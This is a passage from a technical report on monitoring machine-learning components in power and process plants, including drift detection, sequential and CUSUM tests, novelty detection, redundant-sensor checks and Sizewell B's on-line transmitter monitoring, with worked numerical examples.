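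These are sensible measures for an estimate of size, but they don't show how often the model would report a leak in a healthy pump. The simulated pump was healthy for only 10 minutes of each run and leaked for roughly two hours, while a real pump may run for years without a leak. The test data also came from the same nine simulated runs as the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would do on a new run.

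An average can also hide poor accuracy in the cases that matter most. When Godbole and colleagues trained the network on leaks of up to 50 gallons a minute, R² stayed above 0.999. But in some tests, the network tracked small leaks poorly because large ones had dominated its training. It also made larger errors when the leak rate changed quickly. Operators who want early warning should therefore ask for separate error figures for small leaks and growing leaks.

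### A test that can run continuously

Plant operators can't wait for thousands of cases before looking at the results, but repeating an ordinary statistical test every week eventually produces a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twenty independent checks is 64%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this with a method called testing by betting. Each case gets a loss between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a correct output and 1 for an error. The plant chooses a tolerated average loss *e*, a bet size *b* and an acceptable probability of a false alarm *a*. A running score starts at 1. After each confirmed outcome, a program multiplies the score by

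1 + *b*(loss − *e*)

and raises the alarm when the score reaches 1/*a*.

The score works like the money of a gambler who bets that the error rate is above *e*. If the rate stays at or below *e*, the gambler has no advantage, so a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100, however long they play. With *a* = 0.01, the plant can therefore check the score after every case, for years, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1%.

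Suppose the invented plant checks one temperature forecast an hour and counts an error if the forecast is off by more than three degrees. It sets *e* = 0.02, *b* = 5 and *a* = 0.01. A correct forecast multiplies the score by 0.9, an error multiplies it by 5.9, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. If exactly 2% of forecasts are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair.

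If the true error rate is 10%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.1 × ln 5.9 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0827

per case. The alarm needs ln 100 ≈ 4.605, and 4.605 ÷ 0.0827 is about 56 cases. At one forecast an hour, that takes a little over two days. The actual time varies with luck, and three errors at the very start would be enough. If each case were instead an inspection, and the plant did one a month, 56 cases would take more than four and a half years.

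The bet must not be too large. With *b* = 20, each correct forecast would cut the score by 40%, and the score would tend to shrink even if 10% of forecasts were wrong. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the bet using past results, and bet nothing while the average loss so far is at or below the tolerated level.

A long good record can delay the alarm. With a fixed bet, 100 correct forecasts in a row reduce the invented plant's score to about 0.00003, and a 10% error rate would then trigger the alarm after about 183 cases instead of 56. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in the same way with the length of the good period. They reduce the problem by using only recent outcomes, but warn that this can make false alarms more likely. A plant could also restart the score every month, but each restart adds a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in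 a year could be up to about 11%.

The researchers tested the method on photographs, satellite images and data on the decay of a naval gas turbine's compressor. In the turbine experiment, they trained a model on data from the healthy compressor, then had it predict a range for the compressor's condition as the compressor deteriorated. A prediction counted as an error if the true condition lay outside the range. They allowed an error rate of 10% and a 10% chance of a false alarm, tried many widths for the range, and repeated the experiment 50 times. They compared the method with a plain average of the errors, which triggered an alarm as soon as it rose above 10%.

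| Outcomes used | Plain average: mean delay in recordings | Plain average: widths with too many false alarms | Betting test: mean delay in recordings | Betting test: widths with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 | 0% |
| Last 200 | 293 | 0% | 419 | 0% |
| Last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |
| Last 10 | 58 | 60% | 416 | 0% |

The betting test was slower in every row, but its advantage is that it does not require choosing how many outcomes to average. The plain average did well with the last 200 outcomes and badly with the last 10, and a plant may not know in advance which it needs. Results were similar in the other experiments, where the betting test raised no false alarms and the plain average usually had a shorter delay.

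Timans and colleagues assume that the true outcome arrives right after each decision. In a plant, the wait for the outcome adds to the delay before an alarm. Errors also tend to come in clusters. If a hot afternoon makes three forecasts in a row wrong, the invented plant's alarm may sound even though the error rate over the year is below 2%. The test is designed to detect any period when the expected error is too high, but staff who think of 2% as a yearly average may see this as a false alarm.

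### Getting the truth sooner

If staff inspect only the pumps that the model flags, they can't discover the faults it misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pump-months at the invented plant have an early fault. The model flags 50 pump-months, and staff inspect those and find 12 faults. Because they know of no others, the model's sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it is 60%, since the other eight faults are among the 950 pump-months that nobody checked.

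Inspecting a random tenth of the unflagged cases and counting each fault found as ten would correct this on average. But with only eight faults to find, the sample has a 43% chance of containing none of them. It's more efficient to inspect a larger share of the cases whose fault scores are just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results accordingly. Since opening a healthy pump can damage it, staff might begin with a vibration survey or an oil sample.

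Routine inspections already provide some of this evidence. The maintenance planner in the earlier example cancelled them when the model recommended none, and so removed the plant's best chance of finding faults the model had missed.

Engineers introduce seeded faults on purpose, so they know immediately which cases are faulty. They might fit a worn bearing to a pump on a test rig or add the signature of a fault to recorded signals. This can produce hundreds of cases in a few days, and engineers also use the technique to test monitors. The results apply only to faults that resemble the seeded ones. Villarreal and colleagues simulated only malfunctions that began suddenly, so they did not know how their second network would respond to a fault that develops slowly.

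A third option is parallel running, in which the model produces outputs but staff do not see them and maintain the pumps as before. Its main benefit is that the model cannot influence the outcomes. It is slow, because with 50 pumps and a fault on 1 pump-day in 1,000, a year would cover only about 18 faulty pump-days. Running the model on old records is much faster, but it works only if engineers did not train the model on them and the inspection notes show what was wrong. Before parallel running starts, the plant's staff should agree when somebody must reveal a hidden warning, because it may be correct.

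### When a repair removes the evidence

Once staff act on the model's outputs, they change the outcomes they use to judge it. Suppose the pump model recommends an inspection and a technician replaces a slightly worn bearing. The pump then runs well for a year, but staff cannot know whether the old bearing would have failed within a week or lasted another five years.

If the plant counts only breakdowns as faults, this recommendation looks like a false positive, and the more failures the model prevents, the worse its record becomes. If the plant counts every repair as proof of a fault, the model looks accurate whenever a cautious technician replaces a part. Engineers who label the case "no fault" and use it for training would also train the next version to treat the warning signs as harmless.

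The temperature forecasts have the same problem. If the model forecasts 92 degrees and the operator slows the pump, the bearing may reach only 84. The log then shows an error of eight degrees, although the forecast may have been right for the original speed.

Dropping every case in which somebody acted would leave mainly the easy cases, because operators act mostly on high forecasts. It is better to rerun the model with the speed the operator actually chose, if the model accepts a planned speed as an input, and to report the cases with and without action separately.

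For faults, the most practical remedy is to judge the condition of the part instead of what happened to the pump afterwards. The technician records the bearing's condition before repairing anything, measures the wear and keeps the old part. Somebody who hasn't seen the model's output can then grade the bearing's condition on a fixed scale. The grade shows whether there was a fault to find, though not when the bearing would have failed.

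Timans and colleagues cite an argument that a useful model should affect the world around it, so a change in the data can be a sign of success. A fall in the plant's breakdowns is therefore weak evidence about the model's accuracy, because it might reflect good recommendations, newer pumps or more maintenance.

### Estimating accuracy without confirmed outcomes

When outcomes are missing, engineers can try to estimate accuracy from the inputs and outputs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that true answers are often unavailable in operation, so changes in the inputs or in the pattern of predictions serve as proxies for performance. Tests on the inputs alone can show that conditions have changed, but accuracy may still be the same.

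One way to estimate the actual error rate is to use the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 1,000 answers a 98% chance of being right, the expected number of errors is 20. This works only if answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. An overhaul or a new type of fault can change how often answers are right while the confidence values stay the same. Adelard's warning against treating confidence values as probabilities is especially relevant here.

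Engineers can also estimate the current error rate before outcomes are known by reweighting old test results to match current conditions. Suppose the hypothetical pump model's forecasts were wrong in 1% of tests with a cool river and 6% with a warm one. If the river is warm 10% of the time, the expected error rate is 1.5%. If a hot summer raises that share to 40%, the estimate rises to 3%.

The calculation assumes that a warm river still affects the bearing as it did during the tests, which may be untrue after a change of lubricant. It also assumes that the tests covered all present conditions, because reweighting cannot provide an error rate for a river temperature that nobody tested.

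Engineers can also compare two models without waiting for confirmed outcomes. If the models give different yes-or-no answers about a fault in 6% of cases, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates add up to at least 6%. At least one model is therefore wrong in 3% of cases or more.

Agreement between two models proves much less, because models that learned from the same maintenance records may both miss a fault that those records never contained. A broken sensor that both models read can also mislead them both, as it could mislead the separate modules described earlier.

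## Detecting drift away from the training conditions

Inputs arrive every minute, and engineers can compare them with the training data immediately, without waiting the months it can take to confirm whether the outputs were right. A difference shows that conditions have changed. Working out whether the change matters is harder, because plants change all the time and many changes do not harm an AI component.

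### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs that makes the training data unrepresentative of the operating data. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call concept drift "model drift" and suggest that operators consider automated monitoring for both kinds of drift.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, uses probabilities to distinguish data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in P(X), the probability of each combination of inputs X. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability that each output Y is the correct one, given the inputs. Either can occur without the other.

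Suppose that at full speed the bearing in the invented plant always runs 50 degrees hotter than the river. The pump model has learned this rule from data in which the river was mostly between 10 and 15 degrees. A week with the river at 19 degrees is data drift, but the bearing is still 50 degrees hotter than the river, so the forecasts stay right.

Now suppose staff fit a different make of bearing, which vibrates exactly like the old one when healthy but starts to fail at half the vibration. The 20 signals look the same, so there is no data drift. But a vibration reading that used to be harmless now calls for an inspection, and the model will not recommend one. Leest and colleagues consider concept drift difficult to detect because it involves a hidden variable, here the make of the bearing. No test on the inputs alone can reveal the change, so someone has to compare the model's outputs with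 confirmed outcomes or read the maintenance log.

Ordinary changes in a plant can cause either kind of drift, or both:

| Change | Effect on the inputs | Effect on the relation between inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical works starts running at half load overnight | Flows and pressures take values that are rare in the training data | Possibly none, but the model has had little chance to learn the relation at half load |
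| The river warms in summer | Several temperatures rise together | Usually none |
| A boiler switches to wetter wood | Possibly none at first, if no sensor measures moisture | The same fuel flow gives less heat |
| Staff replace a bearing with another make | Often small | The same vibration may indicate a different condition |
| A river thermometer ages and reads two degrees high | The signal rises although the river has not warmed | A reading of 20 degrees now means what 18 used to mean |

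### When data drift is harmless

In the earlier example, a hot summer raised the hypothetical pump model's error rate because its forecasts were wrong in 6% of tests with a warm river and only 1% with a cool one. A cold winter is also data drift, but it would lower the error rate. If the error rate were 1% in both conditions, neither season would change it.

Models usually perform best in the conditions most common in their training data, so Adelard wants the description of an AI component's operating environment to include how often each condition occurs, as well as the limits. Suppose the pump model's envelope ends at a river temperature of 22 degrees, and the river was above 20 for 2% of the test period. If it is now above 20 for 30% of the time, the plant is still inside the envelope, but the error rate from the test period may no longer apply.

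Engineers can make a model less sensitive to drift by training it on a wider range of conditions. According to Adelard, this may reduce accuracy somewhat in the usual conditions, but training on narrower data may lead to more problems later.

Both concept drift and data drift can raise a model's error rate, so a rise alone does not prove concept drift. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several drift detectors on artificial data streams. Those that monitored a model's errors still raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed, even after tuning to avoid false alarms on unchanged data. Anyone who took such an alarm as a sign of concept drift would retrain the model to learn a new relation between inputs and outputs, although that relation had not changed.

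The detector proposed in *What Changed?* made no mistakes in ten runs of each stream and identified the type of drift correctly every time. But a detector that raises a false alarm in about a quarter of runs could still complete ten runs without one. The detector also needed 500 to 1,650 cases to find a drift, which would take 8 to 27 hours at one temperature forecast a minute and more than 40 years at one inspection a month.

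### Building a baseline

Every drift test needs a baseline, the recorded reference data and performance against which engineers compare later behaviour. They can build one in five steps:

1. Choose reference periods. A baseline recorded in March would make every July look like drift, so a river-cooled pump needs at least a full year. Engineers can also keep a separate baseline from the first healthy months in service. Comparing new readings with the training data shows whether the plant has left the conditions the model learned from, and comparing them with those first months shows what has changed since installation.
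2. Separate the operating modes. Suppose a pump ran at part load for 10% of the baseline period but 30% of this month. A test on the pooled data would report drift even if the pump behaved exactly as before in each mode. Pooling can also hide a fault, because a flow that is normal at part load may be far too low at full load.
3. Remove undetected faults. If a technician found a worn bearing in June, the readings from the months before probably show the wear, and leaving them in would make the next worn bearing look normal. Engineers can use repair records to find these periods. But they shouldn't delete every unusual reading, because the baseline would become so narrow that ordinary running set off alarms.
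4. Keep some data that the model has not seen. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data than on new data. Suppose the invented pump model's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.6 degrees on training data and 1.0 on new data. An alarm limit of three standard deviations would be 1.8 degrees if engineers used the training data. About 7% of ordinary forecasts would exceed it, which means roughly 100 alarms a day instead of the intended four.
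5. Record versions. A baseline belongs to one version of the model, one set of sensors with their calibration dates, and one version of the software that scales the signals. When any of these changes, engineers have to decide whether the baseline still applies.

A person should approve each new baseline and be able to explain why the old one no longer fits. If a program updated the baseline automatically every week, a slowly wearing bearing could pass as normal, just as it could with a model that keeps learning.

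### Testing one signal at a time

The simplest test is a range check, which raises an alarm when a reading is above the highest or below the lowest baseline value for that operating mode. It is easy to understand and quickly catches large changes, but it can miss smaller ones. For example, if baseline bearing temperatures run from 60 to 85 degrees, the average could rise from 70 to 78 without any reading leaving the range.

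Engineers can detect such a change by comparing the whole distribution of recent readings with the baseline. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over all *u* of |F(*u*) − G(*u*)|

Here, F(*u*) is the share of baseline readings at or below the value *u*, and G(*u*) is the same share for recent readings. If 40% of the invented plant's baseline bearing temperatures were at or below 70 degrees, compared with 15% of those from the past day, the gap between F and G at 70 degrees is 0.25. The program calculates this gap at every temperature, and D is the largest of these gaps.

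The test then calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains that, with large samples, the same calculation works for any continuous signal, such as pressure or temperature.

Large samples can also make trivial changes look important. If engineers compare 1,440 independent readings with another 1,440, D exceeds about 0.05 by chance in only 5% of tests. A shift in the average of about an eighth of a standard deviation can produce a gap that large. If the bearing temperature has a standard deviation of three degrees, the test could report drift for a change of 0.4 degrees, which may have no effect on the forecasts. Engineers should decide in advance how large a change must be to matter.

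### Testing many signals together

Testing each signal separately misses drift that affects only the correlations between them. Suppose a simplified pump runs at high speed with high flow half the time and at low speed with low flow the other half. After a control fault, flow is low when speed is high and high when speed is low. Speed and flow are each still high half the time, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is zero for both signals.

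A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can find this change because it compares complete records. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two records. The score is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average similarity within the baseline) + (average similarity within recent data) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

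Suppose two records for the simplified pump have a similarity of 1 if they match, 0.1 if they differ in one signal and 0.01 if they differ in both. Two random baseline records either match or differ in both signals, so their average similarity is 0.505. The same is true of two recent records. But a baseline record and a recent record always differ in exactly one signal, so their similarity is 0.1. MMD² is therefore 0.505 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.81, whereas it would be zero if the distributions were the same.

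To get this sensitivity, engineers must choose how quickly the similarity score falls with distance, and a poor choice can hide a real change. The result is also a single number, which doesn't show the operator which of 20 signals to investigate.

### SafeML

SafeML applies distances of this kind to a model in operation. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes how SafeML measures the distance between the cumulative distributions of operating data and training data, and uses it to judge how far to trust the model's outputs. When the distance is too large, the system can flag the outputs as unreliable and take a safer action, or ask a person to intervene.

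The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance uses only the largest gap between the two curves, while the Cramér–von Mises distance adds up squared gaps along their whole length. The Anderson-Darling distance gives extra weight to the extremes, which may suit a plant where the hottest readings matter most.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount the values in one set must change to match the other. If every bearing temperature rises by three degrees, the distance is three degrees. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the data move further away, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the two sets stop overlapping.

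To turn the distance into a p-value, a program draws many random samples from the training data and measures how far each is from the full training set. The p-value is the share of samples that are at least as far from it as the new data is.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues used SafeML to check a traffic-sign classifier in a simulated convoy of vehicles. Their formula flags an image as unreliable if any of its three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or lower, although their text at one point describes a rule that requires all three. If the channels were independent, the "any" rule would flag about 3% of ordinary images and the "all" rule would flag one in a million. Engineers adapting SafeML to a plant with 20 signals would also have to choose between these rules. They would need new evidence that the method works, because results from a simulated convoy are a poor guide to its performance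 on pumps. Other researchers have extended SafeML to time series and to models that predict numbers, which are closer to the pump model's temperature forecasts.

### Why the stated error rates can be wrong

The problem of repeated tests, described earlier, is worse with many signals. A plant that tested 20 signals every hour, with a 1% false positive rate per test, could expect about five false alarms a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that drift monitoring repeats a test across many signals and periods but usually relies on default thresholds designed for a single test.

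The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. With 20 signals, each test would use a threshold of 0.05% instead of 1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in that hour at or below 1%. But *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* notes that the correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the average of one signal shifts by three times its standard error (the typical random error in an average). A simple test of the average would detect the shift 66% of the time at the 1% threshold, but only 32% at 0.05%.

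Plant signals are also correlated with each other. If ten thermometers respond to the same river, one unusually warm afternoon can set off ten alarms. The Bonferroni correction still keeps the false alarm rate below its limit, but it is stricter than necessary because the ten tests largely repeat one another.

Correlation over time is a more serious problem, because it makes the p-values wrong. A heavy bearing cannot cool much in a minute, so each temperature reading is close to the last. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily as the time between readings grows, a day's 1,440 readings contain about as much information about the mean as 76 independent ones. With 76 readings in each sample, the 5% limit for D would be about 0.22 instead of 0.05. A standard test that treats all 1,440 as independent would therefore report drift on many ordinary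 days.

Overlapping periods cause a similar problem. If a program tests the last 24 hours of readings every minute, each test shares all but one of its readings with the previous test. A test with a false positive rate of *a* gives a false alarm about once every 1/*a* tests, but *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that this holds only if successive results are independent. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) warns that overlapping periods worsen the false alarm problem of repeated tests. An hour of unusual readings stays in the window for a day and can keep setting off the alarm.

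Engineers can reduce these effects by testing hourly averages or comparing whole days with whole days. They can also run the test on old records from healthy periods and count the alarms, which is better evidence of the false alarm rate than the nominal p-value.

### Adding up small shifts

The tests above compare batches of data, so engineers have to wait for a batch to fill. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, updates with every reading and adds up deviations that are too small to trigger an alarm individually. A program first converts each reading into

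*z* = (reading − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation

It then updates a running sum S, which starts at zero:

S = max(0, S + *z* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit *h*. The allowance *k* makes the sum fall back towards zero during normal running, when *z* averages zero. Engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. To detect downward shifts, the program keeps a second sum with the sign of *z* reversed:

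T = max(0, T − *z* − *k*)

Suppose *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and the invented pump's bearing starts running slightly warm. The next eight values of *z* are 1.2, 0.3, 1.9, 0.8, 1.6, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.9. All are below 2, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would not go off. But the corresponding values of *S* are 0.7, 0.5, 1.9, 2.2, 3.3, 3.9, 4.8 and 5.2, and the last is above *h*, which triggers the alarm.

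The sum also gives estimates of when the shift began and how large it is. S has been above zero for eight readings, so the shift probably began about eight minutes ago. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the size of the shift by dividing S by that number of readings and adding *k*, which here gives 5.2 ÷ 8 + 0.5 = 1.15 standard deviations.

The chapter compares the average number of readings before an alarm for the two-sided CUSUM and a simple limit of three standard deviations on each reading:

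| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple limit and raises fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for a large, sudden shift, so many users run both. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also describes starting the sums at half of *h* after a restart, in case an adjustment has not worked. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

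A false alarm every 465 readings may be acceptable in a factory that measures a few parts a day. At one reading a minute, the same rate produces about three false alarms a day for each signal, or about 60 a day for the pump model's 20 signals. With hourly averages, each signal would give a false alarm about once every 19 days, but a shift of one standard deviation of the hourly average would take about ten hours to detect.

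All of these figures assume independent, normally distributed readings and a correctly measured baseline. Slow signals violate the independence assumption because each reading is close to the last. If a bearing stays one standard deviation above its average for 11 minutes, S grows by 0.5 each minute and reaches 5.5. A warm afternoon could cause this, so a CUSUM on raw bearing temperatures would probably raise far more false alarms than the table shows. It is better to monitor the residual, which is the difference between the measured temperature and the temperature expected for the current speed and river temperature. This removes much of the ordinary variation, though successive residuals may still be correlated.

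### Recognising a single unfamiliar input

Drift tests look for a lasting change across many readings. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the AI component was trained on, and the component may immediately give a wrong output for it. Naveed and colleagues count new situations, corrupted readings and malicious inputs as out-of-distribution.

Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, list five families of methods, which they call novelty detection:

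- Probabilistic methods estimate how likely an input would be under the training distribution, and flag unlikely ones.
- Distance-based methods measure how far the input is from the nearest training examples.
- Reconstruction-based methods use a model that has learned to reproduce normal inputs, and flag inputs that it reproduces badly.
- Domain-based methods draw a boundary around the training data.
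- Information-theoretic methods check how much the input would change a measure of the disorder in the data.

Villarreal and colleagues' detector for recirculation pumps, described earlier, is a reconstruction-based method. It missed a tube leak that probably had little effect on its signals. Any of these methods would miss a plant problem that barely changes the model's inputs.

The choice of distance also affects which inputs look unfamiliar. Suppose flow and pressure in the invented plant have a correlation of 0.9, and engineers express both in standard deviations from their averages. One reading has flow and pressure both at +2, and another has flow at +2 and pressure at −2. The straight-line distance from the average is 2.8 for both readings. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, is about 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because high flow with low pressure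 is very unusual in this pump.

Walker and colleagues consider the Mahalanobis distance hard to interpret. They prefer to find the nearest training example by straight-line distance and then report the largest difference in any one signal (the Chebyshev distance). An operator can then see which signal is unusual.

### What Idaho National Laboratory found

Walker and colleagues tested these ideas on three and a half years of data from a condensate pump and its motor at a nuclear plant. They trained several models to predict the temperature of the stator, the stationary part of the motor. The training data included only points where the water temperature difference between intake and output was 15 degrees Fahrenheit or less. All 972 test points had larger differences, so they lay outside the training range.

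An isolation forest identified 94% of these points as unfamiliar. This method repeatedly splits the data at random values, and an unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The points it missed were all fairly close to the training data.

This result is useful, but operators also need to know the false alarm rate, which the experiment could not measure because no test point came from familiar conditions. If the detector flagged 1% of familiar inputs, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day at one reading a minute. The researchers also separated familiar from unfamiliar data using a single variable, while a real change might involve an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary on their own.

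The experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's own confidence is no substitute for novelty detection. Each model gave a range that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time. For one type of model, a random forest, the range contained it for 43% of the test points nearest the training data and only 4% of the furthest. Another model's ranges contained it for 18% of the nearest points and none of the furthest. A third model's ranges contained it much more often, but only because its ranges for distant points were too wide to be useful.

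### Warning or safeguard

Adelard's 2026 report advises against relying heavily on such detectors. All of them assume that the training data have the same distribution as normal operating data. If engineers never recorded a healthy start-up, the detector may flag every start-up. If their data include an unnoticed fault, it may treat that fault as normal. Adelard also cites research showing that improving detection can reduce the model's accuracy. It recommends making the AI component itself more robust and using the hazard analysis to examine what happens when an unfamiliar input causes an error.

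Walker and colleagues are more positive, but they give the detector a more limited role. Their application for maintenance staff shows the novelty result beside the diagnosis and the model's confidence, so users can see when that confidence may not be supported by enough similar training data. They can then look at the plant measurements before acting.

These positions are compatible. Suppose a detector catches 60% of unfamiliar inputs. If the plant is already safe whatever the AI component does, each correct warning helps, and a missed one leaves the plant as safe as it would be without the detector. If the safety case depends on the detector, 40% of unfamiliar inputs get past the protection. The evidence so far supports using these detectors as warnings, but not relying on them to prevent an accident.

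Even a detector used only to warn operators can do harm if they treat the absence of a warning as approval of the forecast. The message "no unusual inputs found" is more accurate than a green light next to the forecast, but neither should be a reason to skip other checks.

### Adding operating context

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed but not why. Leest and colleagues found that monitoring research concentrates on a model's inputs and outputs and largely neglects the system around it. They cite practitioners' reports that some shifts are harmless, that some failures cause no detectable shift, and that two-sample tests raise too many alarms when nobody has specified what is normal.

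They give the example of an online shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. If the cause is an advertising campaign for older customers, the shop should wait. If it is a competitor's sale, the shop should retrain the model, and if it is a fault in the data software, the shop should repair the software. The statistical alarm would be the same in all three cases.

The invented plant could have the same problem if the flow signal fell by 10%. Operators may have moved to part load as planned, a technician may have fitted a smaller impeller, or a software update may have changed the units. The operating schedule, work orders and software change log would help staff tell these cases apart much faster than another test on the flow signal would.

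Leest and colleagues classify such information by the part of the system it concerns, the aspect it describes and how people record it. For the pump, it could include the current operating mode, the effect of river temperature on several other signals, and the minimum flow expected at full speed. In the organisations they discuss, much of this knowledge is in chat messages, old documents and individual engineers' heads. A nuclear plant already keeps formal records of maintenance and operating modes, so the main job may be to connect those records to the monitor.

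The review describes how researchers use context but doesn't measure how many false alarms it prevents. Context may also make a real alarm easier to dismiss. If a bearing starts to fail in the same week as a planned change to part load, staff may blame every change in the data on the load change. To prevent this, they can write down beforehand how much each signal should change, then investigate any that change more.

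## Using plant signals to tell sensor faults, process changes and model errors apart

If no work order or software log records the cause of a change in the data, staff have to work it out from the plant's measurements.

Suppose the invented pump model forecasts a bearing temperature of 72 degrees, and an hour later the thermometer reads 77. The log would record the same five-degree error in any of three cases. The process may have changed, with the bearing heating up because it is short of oil. The thermometer may be reading five degrees high while the bearing is really at 72. Or the bearing may be healthy and 77 degrees normal for the conditions, in which case the model was wrong.

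The log can also show no error when something is wrong. If the thermometer has read five degrees high for a week, the model starts from a high reading and forecasts 77. The thermometer later reads 77 as well, although the bearing is at 72.

*Twenty Years and Counting* (Eggers and Anderson, 2023) lists five possible causes of an unusual reading: normal process fluctuations, human actions, environmental changes, failing equipment and cyber incidents. To tell these causes apart, staff need an expected value from a source other than the AI component.

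### The order of checks

Staff can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Check signal quality. They look for old time stamps, missing or impossible values, and readings that never change. A working vibration sensor on a running pump always shows some movement, so a flat line usually means that the sensor or its data link has failed.
2. Compare sensors that measure the same quantity.
3. Check physical balances, such as whether the water entering a pipe also leaves it.
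4. Look at related equipment. If a second pump on the same river has also warmed by three degrees, the river is a likelier cause than the bearing.
5. Test the AI component. Engineers replace any suspect input with a checked value and rerun the model. If the forecast is now right, the input was to blame. If it is still wrong, the model may have made an error, or the relation it learned may no longer hold.

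Each step relies on readings that the earlier steps have checked. A frozen flow meter, for example, can make a balance falsely indicate a leak. Engineers who checked the model first might retrain it on faulty readings. A pump model trained on a thermometer that reads five degrees high would learn to forecast temperatures five degrees too high.

This order is for finding the cause. An operator who sees a high bearing temperature should treat the reading as real until a check shows otherwise.

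### Comparing redundant sensors

The simplest expected value for a sensor is the reading from another sensor in the same place. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings do not show which. With three, the one that differs from the other two is probably wrong. Rick Rusaw of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, puts the minimum number of sensors for averaging at "probably three, ideally four" in Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*.

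Averaging also reduces random error. If four thermometers each have an independent error of 0.5 degrees, their average has an error of 0.25. But a faulty sensor shifts the average. Suppose four thermometers on the invented pump's bearing read 70, 70, 70 and 74. The average is 71, so the faulty thermometer appears to be three degrees high instead of four, and the healthy ones appear to be one degree low. The median is 70, so compared with it the faulty thermometer is four degrees high and the healthy ones show no error.

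### Drifting instruments at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, uses on-line monitoring to find pressure transmitters that have drifted. These devices turn pressure into an electrical signal, and plants also use them to work out levels and flows. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* (Coble, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) reports that US plants typically recalibrate all safety-related sensors at every refuelling outage. Sizewell B used to do the same for its transmitters. Recalibration carries its own risk. EPRI's *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (2006) reports that technicians' mistakes upset about 5% of the transmitters during an outage.

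The plant typically has four to eight sensors for each quantity. A program averages their readings, and an analyst compares each sensor's deviation from the average with a limit. The data include readings from start-up and shutdown, because a sensor can be accurate at full pressure but wrong at low pressure.

The limit has to allow for error in the average itself. In EPRI's steam pressure example, the errors the plant already allows for combine to 0.94 bar. The average could be wrong by 0.5 bar, which leaves a limit of 0.44 bar.

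Between 2000 and 2005, staff compared on-line monitoring with manual calibration for 64 transmitters over three operating cycles. This gave 175 comparisons:

| | Technician made no adjustment | Technician adjusted the transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| **On-line monitoring passed the transmitter** | 133 | 12 |
| **On-line monitoring flagged the transmitter** | 22 | 8 |

EPRI emphasises that on-line monitoring agreed with the technicians, or erred on the side of caution, in all but 12 cases. However, it flagged only eight of the 20 transmitters that technicians adjusted, a sensitivity of 40%, and the other 22 of its 30 flags were for transmitters that they did not adjust. Monitoring agreed with the technicians in 81% of cases, but a program that passed every transmitter would have agreed with them in 89%.

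Manual calibration is an imperfect reference, though. EPRI counted a transmitter as bad whenever a technician adjusted it, even if the error was marginal. Manual calibration also does not account for the effects of working temperature and pressure on some transmitters. In the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, staff who reviewed industry calibration data attributed most of the few disagreements to possible errors in the manual method.

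The same draft gives a miss rate of about 0.5% of calibrations at Sizewell B, compared with 6.9% in EPRI's count. The draft does not give the number of calibrations, so the difference could reflect better monitoring, more data or a different way of counting disputed cases.

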